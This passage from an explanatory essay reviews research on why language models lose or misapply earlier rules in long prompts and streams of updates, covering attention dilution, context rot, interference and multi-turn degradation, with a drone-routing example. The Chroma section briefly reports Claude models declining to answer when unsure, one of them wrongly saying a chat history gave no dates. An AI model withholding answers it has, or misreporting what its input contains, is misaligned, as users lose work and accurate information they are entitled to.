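| 2,000 | 60% | 99% | over 99% |
| 18,000 | 14% | 90% | over 99% |
| 38,000 | 7% | 81% | over 99% |
| 200,000 | 1.5% | 45% | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 14% | 90% |

The lead a token needs to get half of the weight grows slowly with prompt length. It is about $\ln n$, which is 7.6 at 2,000 tokens, 10.5 at 38,000 and 13.8 at a million. A head that favors the rule by a wide margin can therefore still pick it out in a very long prompt, but a modest preference loses most of its effect within an hour of position reports. The 08:40 amendment arrives when the context is already 18,000 tokens long, so with $d=8$ it starts with 14% of the weight and has about 7% by 09:30.

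### Why trained models depart from the formula

Heads in a trained model give competing tokens different scores. Xiang measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores that a head gave to the tokens it could read in Pythia-160M, a small research model whose makers also released copies from earlier stages of training. Before training, the median gap was about 2. After training, it was 17 to 18 in the first few layers, and in deeper layers it was so large that the computer rounded the smallest weights to zero.

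A gap of 17 between the best and worst token shows that a head can be very selective, but not that it selects the hospital rule. The lead $d$ depends on the token the head is attending from, and "what is the fastest route to the survey point?" shares no words with a rule about hospitals. The rule might have a lead of 16 for a question about the hospital, but only 8 for the route question. Dilution would then hardly reduce attention to the rule for the hospital question at any length in the table, but would reduce it greatly for the route question.

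The lead is also limited, because most current models rescale each vector to a standard length before computing attention, and the trained weights then set a maximum for any score. Dilution therefore overcomes any lead once the text is long enough, which might take ten thousand tokens for one head and a billion for another.

Attention sinks, often the very first token, also change the arithmetic. Suppose that a sink has a lead of 12 and the rule a lead of 8. The rule's weight is then 1.8% at 2,000 tokens and 1.5% at 38,000, because the sink accounts for most of the total in both cases. The rule contributes little to the head's output at either length, but its contribution hardly shrinks. (The combined weight of the unrelated tokens does grow, from about 1% to 19%, so the rule's contribution arrives mixed with more of everything else.)

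The formula also describes one step of attention, but a model has many layers. A token that arrived at 08:41, when the context was half as long, may contain information from the amendment, and later tokens can get that information by attending to that token. The information can therefore reach the answer even if the last token gives no weight to the amendment itself. Whether this makes up for dilution has to be measured.

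### How fast the prompt's trace fades

Xiang's preprint, which has a single author and covers models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, measures the fading inside the network. The method takes two different prompts and follows both with exactly the same human-written text. At each later token, it compares the model's hidden state (the vector that a token has after a given layer) in the two runs. Since the later text is identical, any difference must come from the prompts. Xiang calls this difference the prompt offset:

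$$\Delta_l(t)=h_l(x'\!\circ c,\;t)-h_l(x\circ c,\;t)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the two prompts, $c$ is the shared text, $\circ$ joins a prompt to the shared text, and $h_l$ is the hidden state after layer $l$, at the $t$-th token of the shared text. The prompts were sentences of about 30 tokens. In some pairs they differed by one word, in others one was a paraphrase or a French translation of the other, and in the rest they were unrelated. There were a hundred pairs of each kind, and each pair was followed by eight different Wikipedia passages.

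The offset shrank roughly as a power of the distance from the prompt,

$$\lVert\Delta_l(t)\rVert\propto t^{-\alpha}$$

If a prompt's influence were proportional to its share of evenly spread attention, $\alpha$ would be 1, and ten times as much text would leave a tenth of the offset. In trained models, $\alpha$ was close to 1 in the first layer and about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first few layers, where ten times as much text left between 20% and 28% of the offset. Training made the offset fade faster, since untrained models with the same design had an $\alpha$ of only about 0.2 to 0.5.

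The effect of replacing a sentence with an unrelated one faded at practically the same rate as the effect of changing one word (0.70 and 0.69 in a late layer of the trained Pythia-160M). A bigger difference between prompts produced a bigger initial offset, but the offset did not last proportionally longer. This is slightly discouraging in the hospital example, because 800 m and 550 m differ by a single number, so the offset starts small.

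Part of the measured decay is a change in the offset's direction. Xiang averaged the offset over the eight passages, which cancels any component whose direction varies between passages. In the later layers of Pythia-160M, the exponents were 0.58 to 0.67 with this cancellation and 0.52 to 0.57 without it. Some information about the prompt may therefore survive in a form that depends on the text that follows. This would make it harder to read off, but the model could still use it.

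### Direct and relayed influence

The prompt can affect a later token directly, when that token attends to the prompt, or by relay, when it attends to a token of the shared text that has already taken in information from the prompt. Relay explains why untrained models retain so much of the offset. Beyond the first layer, 73% to 97% of the offset that remained late in the text had come by relay, and the relayed part barely decayed.

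Training weakens relay early, between steps 128 and 512 in Pythia-160M, after roughly 0.3 to 1 billion tokens. At that stage the first token still received at most 0.3% of attention in every layer that Xiang checked, so attention sinks cannot have started the fading, though they could contribute to it later.

By the end of training, the two paths are hard to separate. In the later layers, the direct part decayed with an exponent of about 0.4 and the relayed part with one of about 0.2. Their sum decayed faster than either part, with an exponent of about 0.6, because the two parts increasingly pointed in opposite directions and cancelled. Xiang treats only the sum as reliable here.

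A chart of attention weights can therefore also mislead someone trying to diagnose a lost rule. It leaves out relay, so it can show almost no attention to a rule that still affects the output through later tokens. It can also show high attention to the prompt when the weight is going to attention sinks, such as the first token or punctuation. In Xiang's tests, attention to the prompt predicted the rate of fading only during a short period of training, around steps 512 to 1,000.

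Better evidence that dilution is involved comes from an intervention. Xiang raised the scores of prompt tokens by an amount that grew with the logarithm of the context's length, as the formula requires for a constant weight. In a late layer of the trained model, $\alpha$ fell from 0.65 to 0.25. The same boost applied to a stretch of text just after the prompt reduced it only to 0.53. (Rescaling attention in this way is also a possible remedy, with costs of its own.)

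### A theorem with a very distant horizon

Xiang also proves an upper limit on the offset. For a model with $L$ layers and a prompt of $P$ tokens,

$$\lVert\Delta_L(t)\rVert\le C_L\,\frac{P\,(L+\ln t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

where $C_L$ depends on the model but not on $t$. The $1/t$ comes from dilution and the powers of $\ln t$ from relay. For any fixed model $t$ eventually outgrows any power of its logarithm, so the prompt's influence on the next token, given the text since, must in the end shrink towards zero.

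The limit has no practical use at present lengths. Xiang estimates that it becomes informative only when $t$ is much larger than $P e^{g}$, where $g$ is the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores. With a 30-token prompt and a gap of 17, that product exceeds 700 million tokens. The longest measurement in the study covers 2,048 tokens. At these lengths the theorem allows offsets far larger than any the model could produce, so it neither predicts the exponents of 0.55 to 0.7 nor conflicts with them.

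The measured curve also can't safely be extended to the drone's 36,000 tokens of reports. In the two trained Qwen models, a second family that Xiang tested, the decay slowed in most layers towards the end of the measured range, and Xiang could only partly explain why. Hidden states are also only an indirect measure of behaviour. A small remaining difference may be enough to change an answer, and a rule can survive in the text itself. When the models wrote freely for 512 tokens, a simple classifier that saw only a short window of their latest words could still identify the language of the original prompt over 80% of the time, but it could not recover one-word details.

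### Length without loss of retrieval

Dilution suggests that a model does worse in long prompts because it can no longer find the information it needs. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested this explanation by making the information as easy to find as they could. They split short problems into the evidence and the question, put the evidence at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, and filled the space between with essays by Paul Graham. The four tasks were adding up three of 50 listed variables, school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions on academic subjects (MMLU) and writing short programs (HumanEval).

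In separate runs, they asked two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to recite the evidence and the question, and counted a recitation as correct only if it matched word for word. With MMLU prompts extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama recited 970 of 1,000 problems perfectly, as many as with short prompts, but its accuracy at answering them was 24 points lower. On the addition task, Llama's score fell 59 points, from 96% without filler to 37% at 7,000 tokens, while its recitation score fell only 8 points.

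The essays might have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space. Accuracy improved but did not fully recover. With 30,000 blank tokens, Llama still lost 48 points on addition, and Mistral lost 30 on school mathematics. They then moved the blank space before the evidence, so that the evidence and question were next to each other at the end of the prompt. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral.

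The most surprising control removed the filler from attention altogether. They masked it, so that the models could attend only to the evidence and the question, which stayed as far apart as before. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Task | Llama, no gap | 7,500 masked tokens | 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no gap | 7,500 masked tokens | 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
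| Adding variables | 97.0 | 62.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 55.0 | 32.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1 | 82.8 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 59.7 | 49.4 |
| Academic questions | 62.8 | 46.9 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 46.3 | 42.0 |
| Programming | 57.3 | 35.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.3 | 26.9 |

Dilution can't explain these losses, because masked tokens take no attention and so $n$ in the formula is the same as in the short prompt. What remains is distance. Both models represent the order of tokens through the distance between them, and Du and colleagues suspect that training leaves models less able to handle distances they have seldom met. Veseli and colleagues had a similar suspicion about nearly full context windows. (Mistral's window is 32,000 tokens, so the longest prompts nearly filled it. Llama's is 128,000.)

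In the test with blanks in front of the evidence, the distance between evidence and question is the same at every length, but the model can still attend to the blanks, so they can compete with the evidence for attention weight. Models lost accuracy in this test and also in the control that removes the competition but lets the distance grow. "Context length alone" therefore probably covers at least two causes, which could call for different repairs.

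The term "perfect retrieval" also needs some care, because a model that can recite the evidence, or restate it when probed, did not necessarily retrieve it while solving the problem. But in one of the paper's examples, a single answer shows both retrieval and failure. The problem stated that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1 and x3 is x2 plus 46. With 25,000 blank tokens before the question, the model wrote that x2 equals 100, but three steps later it wrote that it could not work out x3 because it did not have the value of x2.

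The larger commercial models did much better. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost nothing on addition, 7 points on school mathematics, 3.1 on programming and 1 on academic questions. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on school mathematics and lost less than 4 on each of the others. All of these results fall outside the range of 13.9% to 85% that Du and colleagues give for the overall losses. They also tested a Claude model, but its figures are hard to rely on because the paper names it Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the text and Claude 3.5 in the table, and two of its four rows of results are identical. They did not measure recitation on the commercial models, which sometimes refused to recite, so the claim about perfect retrieval is based on two small open models from 2023 and 2024. Reciting the evidence before solving the problem reduced the losses.

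### Context rot

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) gave the problem one of its popular names. It is a broader test, covering 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Qwen3 family. Chroma has a commercial interest in the conclusion that long prompts work badly, because it sells retrieval software, which selects text for a prompt so that a developer need not send everything. It published its code, so others can check the results.

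In most of its experiments, Chroma hid one sentence, the "needle", in a long document and asked models about it. Models do very well on the usual version of this test, in which the question repeats the needle's wording. Chroma wrote eight needles for each question, varying how close they were to it in meaning, and tested them at eight prompt lengths and eleven positions. In short prompts, the stronger models could answer using any of the needles. As the prompts grew, accuracy fell faster for needles that were less similar to the question. Each question and needle stayed the same as filler was added, so the difficulty of matching them cannot alone explain the drop.

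This result applies to the drone because the route question resembles the amendment much less than a restatement probe does. An assistant could pass the probe at every prompt length and still become less likely to apply the amendment to a route as the prompt grows. Chroma found no notable effect of position in this task, whereas the earlier experiments produced a U-shaped curve.

The kind of filler also mattered. All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the document's sentences than when the essays kept their normal order, even though a stray sentence might be expected to stand out more in a coherent essay. Xiang found a similar effect inside the network. In the later layers of trained models, the trace of the prompt faded more slowly when the sentences after it were in random order. Xiang tentatively suggests that coherent text gives the model relevant recent material to attend to,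 which displaces the prompt. That would also fit Chroma's result, but neither study tested it. If it is right, a live feed in which every report follows on from the last may weaken the effect of an early rule more than the random filler in many tests does.

Chroma also tested models on 306 questions about long chat histories from the LongMemEval benchmark. It gave each model the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, and then a version of about 300 tokens with only the relevant parts. Every model did better with the short version. Letting the models reason before they answered raised scores on both versions, but a gap remained. This gap does not measure the effect of length alone, because cutting the history also removes misleading passages and the need to search for the relevant one.

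Models from different companies made different errors. Claude models often declined to answer when they were unsure, and Claude Sonnet 4 once replied that the history gave no dates for two events, though it gave both. GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer when the prompt contained a misleading sentence. A benchmark counts both as failures, but a drone crew would much rather be told that the assistant can't find the current distance than be given route B with no warning.

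### Frontier models in the second half of 2026

The models in these studies are at least one generation old, and the best current models find information in far longer prompts. The most common test of this ability is MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution). The model reads a long conversation in which the user makes several very similar requests, eight in the hardest common version, and has to return the reply to one of them, such as the third.

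*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026, reports that the new model scored 100% on prompts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on prompts of 512,000 to a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. These are OpenAI's own results, and the best each model achieved at any reasoning-effort setting.

Progress at Anthropic has been less steady. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*, Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens, against 18.5% for the earlier Sonnet 4.5. The technology site All Things How, summarising Anthropic's own figures for Opus 4.7, reports a steep fall from Opus 4.6.

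| Model | MRCR, shorter prompts | MRCR, longer prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 18.5% (1M) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% (256K) | 76% or 78.3%, depending on the report (1M) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% (256K) | 32.2% (1M) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256K–512K) | 73.8% (512K–1M) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% (256K–512K) | 96.3% (512K–1M) |

The two companies group prompt lengths differently and ran the tests themselves, so small differences between their models mean little. The drop from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 is too large to dismiss for those reasons. A newer model can be worse at using earlier text in a long prompt, so anyone who upgrades an assistant to a new version has good reason to repeat the tests.

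Later Claude models are hard to place on the same scale. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, which reports the model's evaluations, listed two tests under long context, MRCR and GraphWalks. In GraphWalks, the model traces connections through a network described in the prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, lists only ProgramBench under long context. The long-context results in the two cards therefore can't be compared like for like, and neither can those of Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

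### Whether better retrieval means better use

MRCR is harder than spotting an unusual sentence because the model has to distinguish similar requests and keep track of their order. But the prompt specifies exactly what to look for, and the model answers by reproducing a passage. The answer to the 09:30 question is a route, and the question doesn't mention the amendment. GPT-6 Astra's score of 96.3% at up to a million tokens is therefore strong evidence that it could find the amendment among 38,000 tokens if asked for it, but much weaker evidence that it would apply the amendment when choosing a route.

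OpenAI does address the second point in its announcement. It says that earlier models sometimes treated a user's mid-task correction as a new goal and lost the original request or earlier constraints. It says Astra can take in new requirements without dropping the wider task. That is very close to what the drone's crew needs, but OpenAI gives no figure for it.

Tests of reasoning over long prompts, such as GraphWalks, are closer to practical use than MRCR is. But a longer prompt in GraphWalks means a larger network, so, as Chroma points out, a lower score could reflect either the length or the harder problem. Retrieval scores and performance on applied work can also move in opposite directions. According to All Things How, Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, up from 53.4% for Opus 4.6, even as its MRCR scores collapsed. This doesn't make retrieval unimportant,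 since many coding tasks may not need very long prompts.

The evidence so far supports the view that models have become better at finding earlier text. It is reasonable to expect some of that gain to carry over to applying the text, since a model can't apply an amendment it fails to retrieve. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 had also already lost much less accuracy than the small open models when Du and colleagues added blank text. The retrieval scores can't establish how much of the gain carries over in a model from late 2026.

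The drone's crew could test this on their own assistant. They would build two contexts, one of 5,000 tokens and one of 38,000, with the same brief, amendment and question. They would place the amendment 47% of the way through both to keep its relative position the same. In each context they would run a restatement probe and then ask for the fastest route. If the assistant answers 800 m in both probes but switches from route C in the shorter context to route B in the longer one, the extra text has weakened its use of the amendment but not its ability to recite it. A model with a higher retrieval score might make the same mistake.

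## When later inputs resemble or replace earlier ones

Most of the filler in the length experiments was unrelated to the question, but in a live feed, much of the later input concerns the same things as the earlier input. By 09:30, the drone assistant's context contains two distances for one hospital and a long series of positions for the same ground team. Similar items can compete with one another and cause errors, which is called interference. It can affect the use of either the earlier or the later items.

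In retroactive interference, a later item blocks an earlier one that is still valid. If the crew sets a distance of 300 m from a school at 09:10, the assistant might start applying 300 m to the hospital too. In proactive interference, an earlier item persists after it should have been replaced, as when the assistant keeps using 500 m after the 08:40 amendment.

The terms "retroactive interference" and "proactive interference" come from memory experiments in which people learn one answer to a cue and then a different answer to the same cue. Retroactive interference is trouble recalling the first answer, and proactive interference is trouble recalling the second. Retroactive interference is usually stronger in people, as Chattaraj and Raj (2026) note in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, although long practice on the first answer can reverse this.

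Human memory is only a partial analogy. New learning may disturb a person's older memories, but an update leaves a model's stored version of the earlier text unchanged, so the outcome depends on which version the model uses. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) therefore treat human memory as a source of hypotheses and don't claim that people and models share a mechanism.

### Streams of updates

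Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of values for 46 named categories, such as "visual art" or "tools". Each category received between 3 and 400 values, shuffled in among the others, and the model then had to report the latest value for every category. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so it dropped about as much between 10 and 20 updates as between 100 and 200. Accuracy fell more slowly in larger models, but context window size made no measurable difference.

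With few updates, the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the latest one. As updates accumulated, the wrong answers were older values, and with the most updates, models increasingly gave values that had never appeared.

People do better at this. Their recall of the latest value levels off as old ones pile up, and they can partly discard old material when told to. Telling the models to forget all previous updates to a category changed accuracy by less than 10 points at 100 updates, and their errors clustered around where the instruction appeared. A fake exchange, in which a user asked for all the current values and an assistant supplied them, worked much better, but it did so by weakening the influence of everything before it, which in the drone's context would include the hospital rule.

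Adding updates also makes the prompt longer. Wang and Sun addressed this with a second experiment that kept the prompt's length fixed and varied the number of categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly perfect when it had to report two categories and scored below 5% when it had to report all 46. This shows that models find it harder to report more information from the same text, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of updates, which was the same in every prompt.

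Guo and colleagues did isolate it. They reassigned one variable several times among unrelated lines and compared the result with equally long prompts that assigned it only once. Qwen 2.5 7B was nearly perfect on the single assignments and got worse as old values accumulated. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable. In a harder version, each of 36 prompts gave an item 256 old identifiers before the current one:

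| Model | Current identifier | An old identifier | Correct when the item had no old identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 32 | 36 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34 | 2 | 35 |
| GPT-5 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 | 0 | 36 |

The first two models could write one sentence of reasoning before they answered, and the other three reasoned at length. Wang and Sun concluded that reasoning doesn't help and that the weakness is inherent in transformers. Neither claim fits the last three rows well, although these prompts asked for one value at a time and Wang and Sun's asked for 46.

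### Comparing the two directions

Chattaraj and Raj gave models the same kind of stream, with 3 to 300 values for each of 46 categories, then asked for either the first value of every category or the latest. They tested 54 models, 39 of which produced complete results. As the number of values per category rose from 3 to 300, average accuracy fell from 94% to 25% on first values and from 94% to 3% on latest values.

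Each model's score was the area under its accuracy curve, on a logarithmic scale with a maximum of about 188. All 39 models scored higher on first values, so proactive interference was stronger than retroactive interference in every model, the reverse of the usual result in humans. The gap was small for Claude 4.5 Opus (178.4 against 170.3) and large for OpenAI's o1 (186.4 against 22.0).

The o1 score of 22.0 may be misleading. A model would get that score if it answered perfectly with 3 values and got everything wrong with 10 or more. OpenAI's o4-mini has the same score, while the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B has 57.1. A reasoning model that fails completely at 10 values may simply have run out of room to answer, a problem Wang and Sun had with such models on this task. Across all the models, 42.5% of the errors on latest values occurred because the model gave no value.

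The layout of the prompt may also favour first values. They all appear in an opening block of 46 pairs, where each category occurs once. The latest values are scattered over roughly the last 200 pairs, mixed with outdated values. A fairer comparison would scatter the first values too.

Chattaraj and Raj suggest that later values partly overwrite the first one, especially in small models. But the stored first value can't change, so the damage must arise when the model reads it. Their question, "What was the first distance?", is also about a value that no longer applies (500 m), whereas the model must keep applying the hospital rule to routes. The result is therefore better evidence about how obsolete values persist than about how models lose rules that still apply.

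The studies also disagree about which old value models mistakenly give in place of the latest one. When there were only 3 values, Chattaraj and Raj found that wrong answers about the latest one tended towards the start of the stream. Guo and colleagues found the opposite with two old values, where all 54 of Qwen's old-value errors gave the more recent one. The difference doesn't matter for the hospital, which has only one old distance, but for the ground team it determines whether an assistant that makes this error works from a position that is a minute old or ninety minutes old.

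### How an obsolete value wins

Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to test whether the current value could be read from the model's hidden state at the point where it answers. On questions where Qwen 2.5 7B had wrongly given an old value, the classifier assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 82.2%. With shuffled labels, it was between 3% and 7%. Information about the update was therefore present in the hidden state when the models gave an old value.

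They explain this with the arithmetic of dilution, except that the competitors are now a few strong candidates instead of thousands of weak ones. Suppose that the current value's attention score leads each of $k$ old values by $d$, and that the model copies a value with a probability equal to its attention weight. Then

$$P(\text{current})=\frac{e^{d}}{e^{d}+k}$$

With a lead of 2, the current value wins 88% of the time against one old value, 48% against eight and 10% against 64.

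This is a one-layer simplification, and the evidence from real models is mixed. In Qwen, the share of attention going to old values was 19 points higher on wrong answers than on right ones, but Llama showed no clear difference. An intervention in Qwen gives stronger support. In failed runs, Guo and colleagues replaced the keys of the old values with keys from matched runs in which those values belonged to other variables. This restored about half of the current value's lost advantage.

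Mentioning an old value can make a model more likely to answer with it, even when the mention says that the value is obsolete. In 600 pairs of dialogues, Guo and colleagues moved a message of the form "X was an earlier choice and is no longer current" from much earlier in the dialogue to just before the question. The share of Qwen's answers that gave the old value rose from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o never gave the old value, wherever the message was placed. A crew member who writes "remember, it's not 500 m any more" at 09:29 could make a weak model more likely to use 500 m.

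Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, followed the competition over several turns in eight open models. They blocked attention to the message that had stated the old value, then to the one that had stated the new value, and measured how far the model's preference moved each time. Right after an update, all eight depended more on the new message. Four turns later, four of them depended more on the old one, and the other four showed no clear difference. (A model might by then be reading the new value from a later repetition, which this test leaves alone.)

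Age alone is therefore a poor predictor of what information a model will lose. An assistant can keep using an obsolete report while losing the newer one that replaced it. Giving more weight to either recent or early text would correct one of these errors but encourage the other.

### Longer histories and realistic updates

A value rarely changes 256 times in a conversation, but benchmarks of realistic conversations can hide the same error. Under LongMemEval's grading instructions, reproduced in *From Retrieval to Reconstruction* (2026), an answer about an updated fact can include previous information as long as it also gives the updated answer. "It was 500 m and is now 800 m" should pass, and most human readers would accept it too. But a route planner has to use one number, and the score doesn't show which one it would use.

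Guo and colleagues found that current models still fail when each update depends on the ones before it. Given logs of 2,048 operations that moved parcels among 16 slots, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly named the parcel that ended up in a given slot in 9 of 40 cases. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 18 cases and reached its output limit in another nine. Both models were right in all 40 cases when the prompt listed the final contents of the slots.

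They count this as the same kind of failure because Opus's wrong answers named parcels that had been in the slot earlier. But with so many moves, nearly every parcel had probably been there at some time, so a mistake in tracing the moves would produce the same kind of wrong answer. In one example, Opus followed 210 moves correctly and then misread the next, which looks more like an error in a long calculation than interference from an old value.

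The models did much better with rules that changed in part. In 24 invented booking and scheduling scenarios, shared requirements applied to every project that didn't have its own. Some messages changed one field and left the rest, and others withdrew an earlier instruction. A project's own requirement outranked even a later shared one, so following the latest message would sometimes be wrong. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the best action on 88 to 95 of 96 prompts, and their other outputs were incomplete or unreadable rather than wrong. However, the task stated every rule of precedence, which a drone crew may not do.

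### Replace, persist and amend

In the drone's feed, a live update is a new report that adds to or replaces earlier information. It may replace an earlier value, leave a standing constraint unchanged, or change part of one. A standing constraint is a rule given once that stays in force until someone changes or lifts it.

| Relation | Example | What should apply afterwards | Proactive error | Retroactive error |
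|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | A new position for the ground team | The new position | The team's old position | Another team's newer position |
| Persist | A position report after the hospital rule | The rule, unchanged | None, because nothing has replaced the rule | A later distance for a school displaces the hospital's |
| Amend | The 08:40 message | 800 m, with the rest of the 08:00 rule | 500 m | 800 m, but without the condition that only the liaison officer can lift the rule |

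Whether a new position report replaces earlier ones depends on its wording. "The team is at grid 4417" replaces them all, but "the team has moved 200 m north" is useless without the position before it. A feed of reports like the second can't safely drop old ones, and it poses the same problem as the parcels.

Amendments are the easiest to mishandle because a system can both keep the part that changed and lose the part that still applies. *Generation-Based and Emotion-Reflected Memory Update* (2026) describes a scheme that compares stored sentences with new ones and labels each PASS, REPLACE, APPEND or DELETE. If the 08:00 rule is stored as one sentence and the new sentence reads "the hospital distance is now 800 m", the two contradict each other. The scheme therefore chooses REPLACE and deletes the whole old sentence, including the words "until a liaison officer lifts the rule". It could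 change the distance and keep the lifting condition only if it stored them separately.

An amendment's scope matters as much as its content. In an example from *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), a user raises the price limit for one booking to $120. This doesn't change the other booking's authorisation or override a ban set by the business. A change can also affect decisions it doesn't mention. If the assistant approved route B at 08:20 because it cleared 500 m, the 08:40 message cancels that approval. *PACMI* (2026) tests for such chains, in which a second memory depends on the first and a third depends on the second. Each case also includes a related memory that is still valid, to catch systems that discard too much.

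### A rule that someone reports as lifted

Suppose a driver near the survey point reports at 09:20: "The hospital's empty, they've moved everyone out. No need to keep clear of it now." If the assistant takes this message as lifting the rule, even though the driver is not the liaison officer, it will choose route A, which is only 300 m from the building.

The three relations apply to this message only after someone splits it into two parts. "The hospital's empty" is a report of fact, and it replaces the earlier belief that the hospital was occupied. "No need to keep clear" is an attempt to change a rule, which the driver has no power to do, so the rule persists. Route C is still the right answer, ideally with a note that the hospital may be empty and that the liaison officer could lift the restriction. The same words from the liaison officer would make A correct, so whether a message amends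 a rule depends on who sent it as well as what it says. Similarly, in *LASER* (2026), a system for searching technical standards, a correction overrides a clause only if the system can link both to the same passage and establish the correction's authority.

A model that is better at noticing implied changes could do worse in this case. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice when a later remark makes an earlier belief obsolete without saying so. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions a broken leg and later asks for a commuting plan. The best model tested scored 55.2%. But a model that learns to infer from a broken leg that the user can't cycle may also infer from an empty hospital that the rule no longer applies. The inference about cycling is sensible, but the one about the hospital confuses the reason for a rule with the rule itself, and the liaison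 officer may know of ambulances that are due back.

An assistant could instead judge a message by the channel it came through. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) treats direct statements from the user as authorised and information from tools as unendorsed. This would block the driver's report if it arrived through the feed, but not if a crew member pasted it into the chat, because it would then look like the user's own statement. The assistant needs to record who made the claim as well as which channel carried it, and keep that name attached for as long as it keeps the claim.

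*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes another option for contradictory claims, which is to record the conflict and leave it open when no policy settles which claim takes precedence. Here the crew's first message settles this by naming the person who can lift the rule. If two liaison officers gave opposite instructions, the conflict would be real, and the assistant would have good reason to keep to 800 m and ask the crew which officer to follow.

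## When information arrives over several turns

In a conversation, much of the later input is the model's own replies, unlike the position reports, filler and driver's message in the examples so far. If an assistant answers before it has all the facts, its answer becomes part of the text it reads when the rest arrive. A drone crew can hardly avoid such early answers, since nobody knows at 08:00 what the 08:40 message will contain.

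### Splitting an instruction into pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete task instructions into pieces. In one example, a school mathematics problem about a boy making snowballs, the first piece contains only the question of how long it will be before he is ready. Later pieces add that he is preparing for a fight with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. If the pieces arrive in that order, a model that answers after the fourth will give 3 hours, but the fifth changes the answer to 5.

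A second model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It had the whole instruction, revealed at most one piece per message and chose the piece that best fitted the conversation. The tested model got no warning that information was missing. It could ask questions or attempt an answer at any point. The conversation ended when it answered correctly or the pieces ran out, so a wrong answer was not penalized if a later one was right.

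Cutting up and rewording an instruction might lose some of its content. To check this, Laban and colleagues also gave the models all the pieces at once, as a bulleted list in a single prompt. Models scored 95.1% as well on these lists as on the original instructions, so the rewording did little harm. When the same pieces arrived one at a time, the average loss was 39% of the original score. The averages come from 15 models, 600 instructions and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. GPT-4.1 was one of the strongest models in the study:

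| Task | What the model has to produce | Original instruction | Pieces in one prompt | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database | A database query | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Actions | Commands for other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Data-to-text | A caption for a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Math | The answer to a word problem | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
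| Summary | A summary of about 20 documents, with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

In a smaller experiment, the researchers split 31 instructions into between two and eight pieces. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable when an instruction was split into just two pieces, and splitting it further made surprisingly little difference.

Spreading information over several turns isn't harmful in itself, though. When each message added two sentences to a German document and asked for a translation of everything so far, neither model did notably worse than when it got the whole document at once. A model can translate most sentences without seeing the next one. But in the snowball problem, one late fact changes the whole answer, and a new distance from the hospital can change a whole route.

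### A loss of consistency

Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times, which let them compare a model's good runs with its bad ones. For the set of scores $S$ on one instruction, they defined aptitude $A$ and unreliability $U$ as

$$A=\text{percentile}_{90}(S),\qquad U=\text{percentile}_{90}(S)-\text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

When the pieces of an instruction arrived over several turns, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. A model's good and bad runs on the same instruction typically differed by about 50 points.

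On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, these measures make the contrast look larger than it is. If a model succeeds in six runs out of ten, the 90th percentile of its scores is 100 and the 10th is 0, so it gets the highest possible scores for both aptitude and unreliability on that instruction. A model whose chance of success fell from 100% to 60% on every instruction would show no loss of aptitude. The models could often still solve the problem, but a user could not count on it. A crew that tests its assistant once and gets route C has therefore learned little about how reliably the assistant will choose that route.

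Reducing the randomness in the model's choice of words doesn't solve this. Setting GPT-4o's temperature, which controls that randomness, to zero lowered its unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 with the original instructions. With the pieces spread over several turns, unreliability was still 29.7 when both the model's and the simulated user's temperatures were zero. Replies can still differ slightly at that setting, and a different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

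### Whether newer models do better

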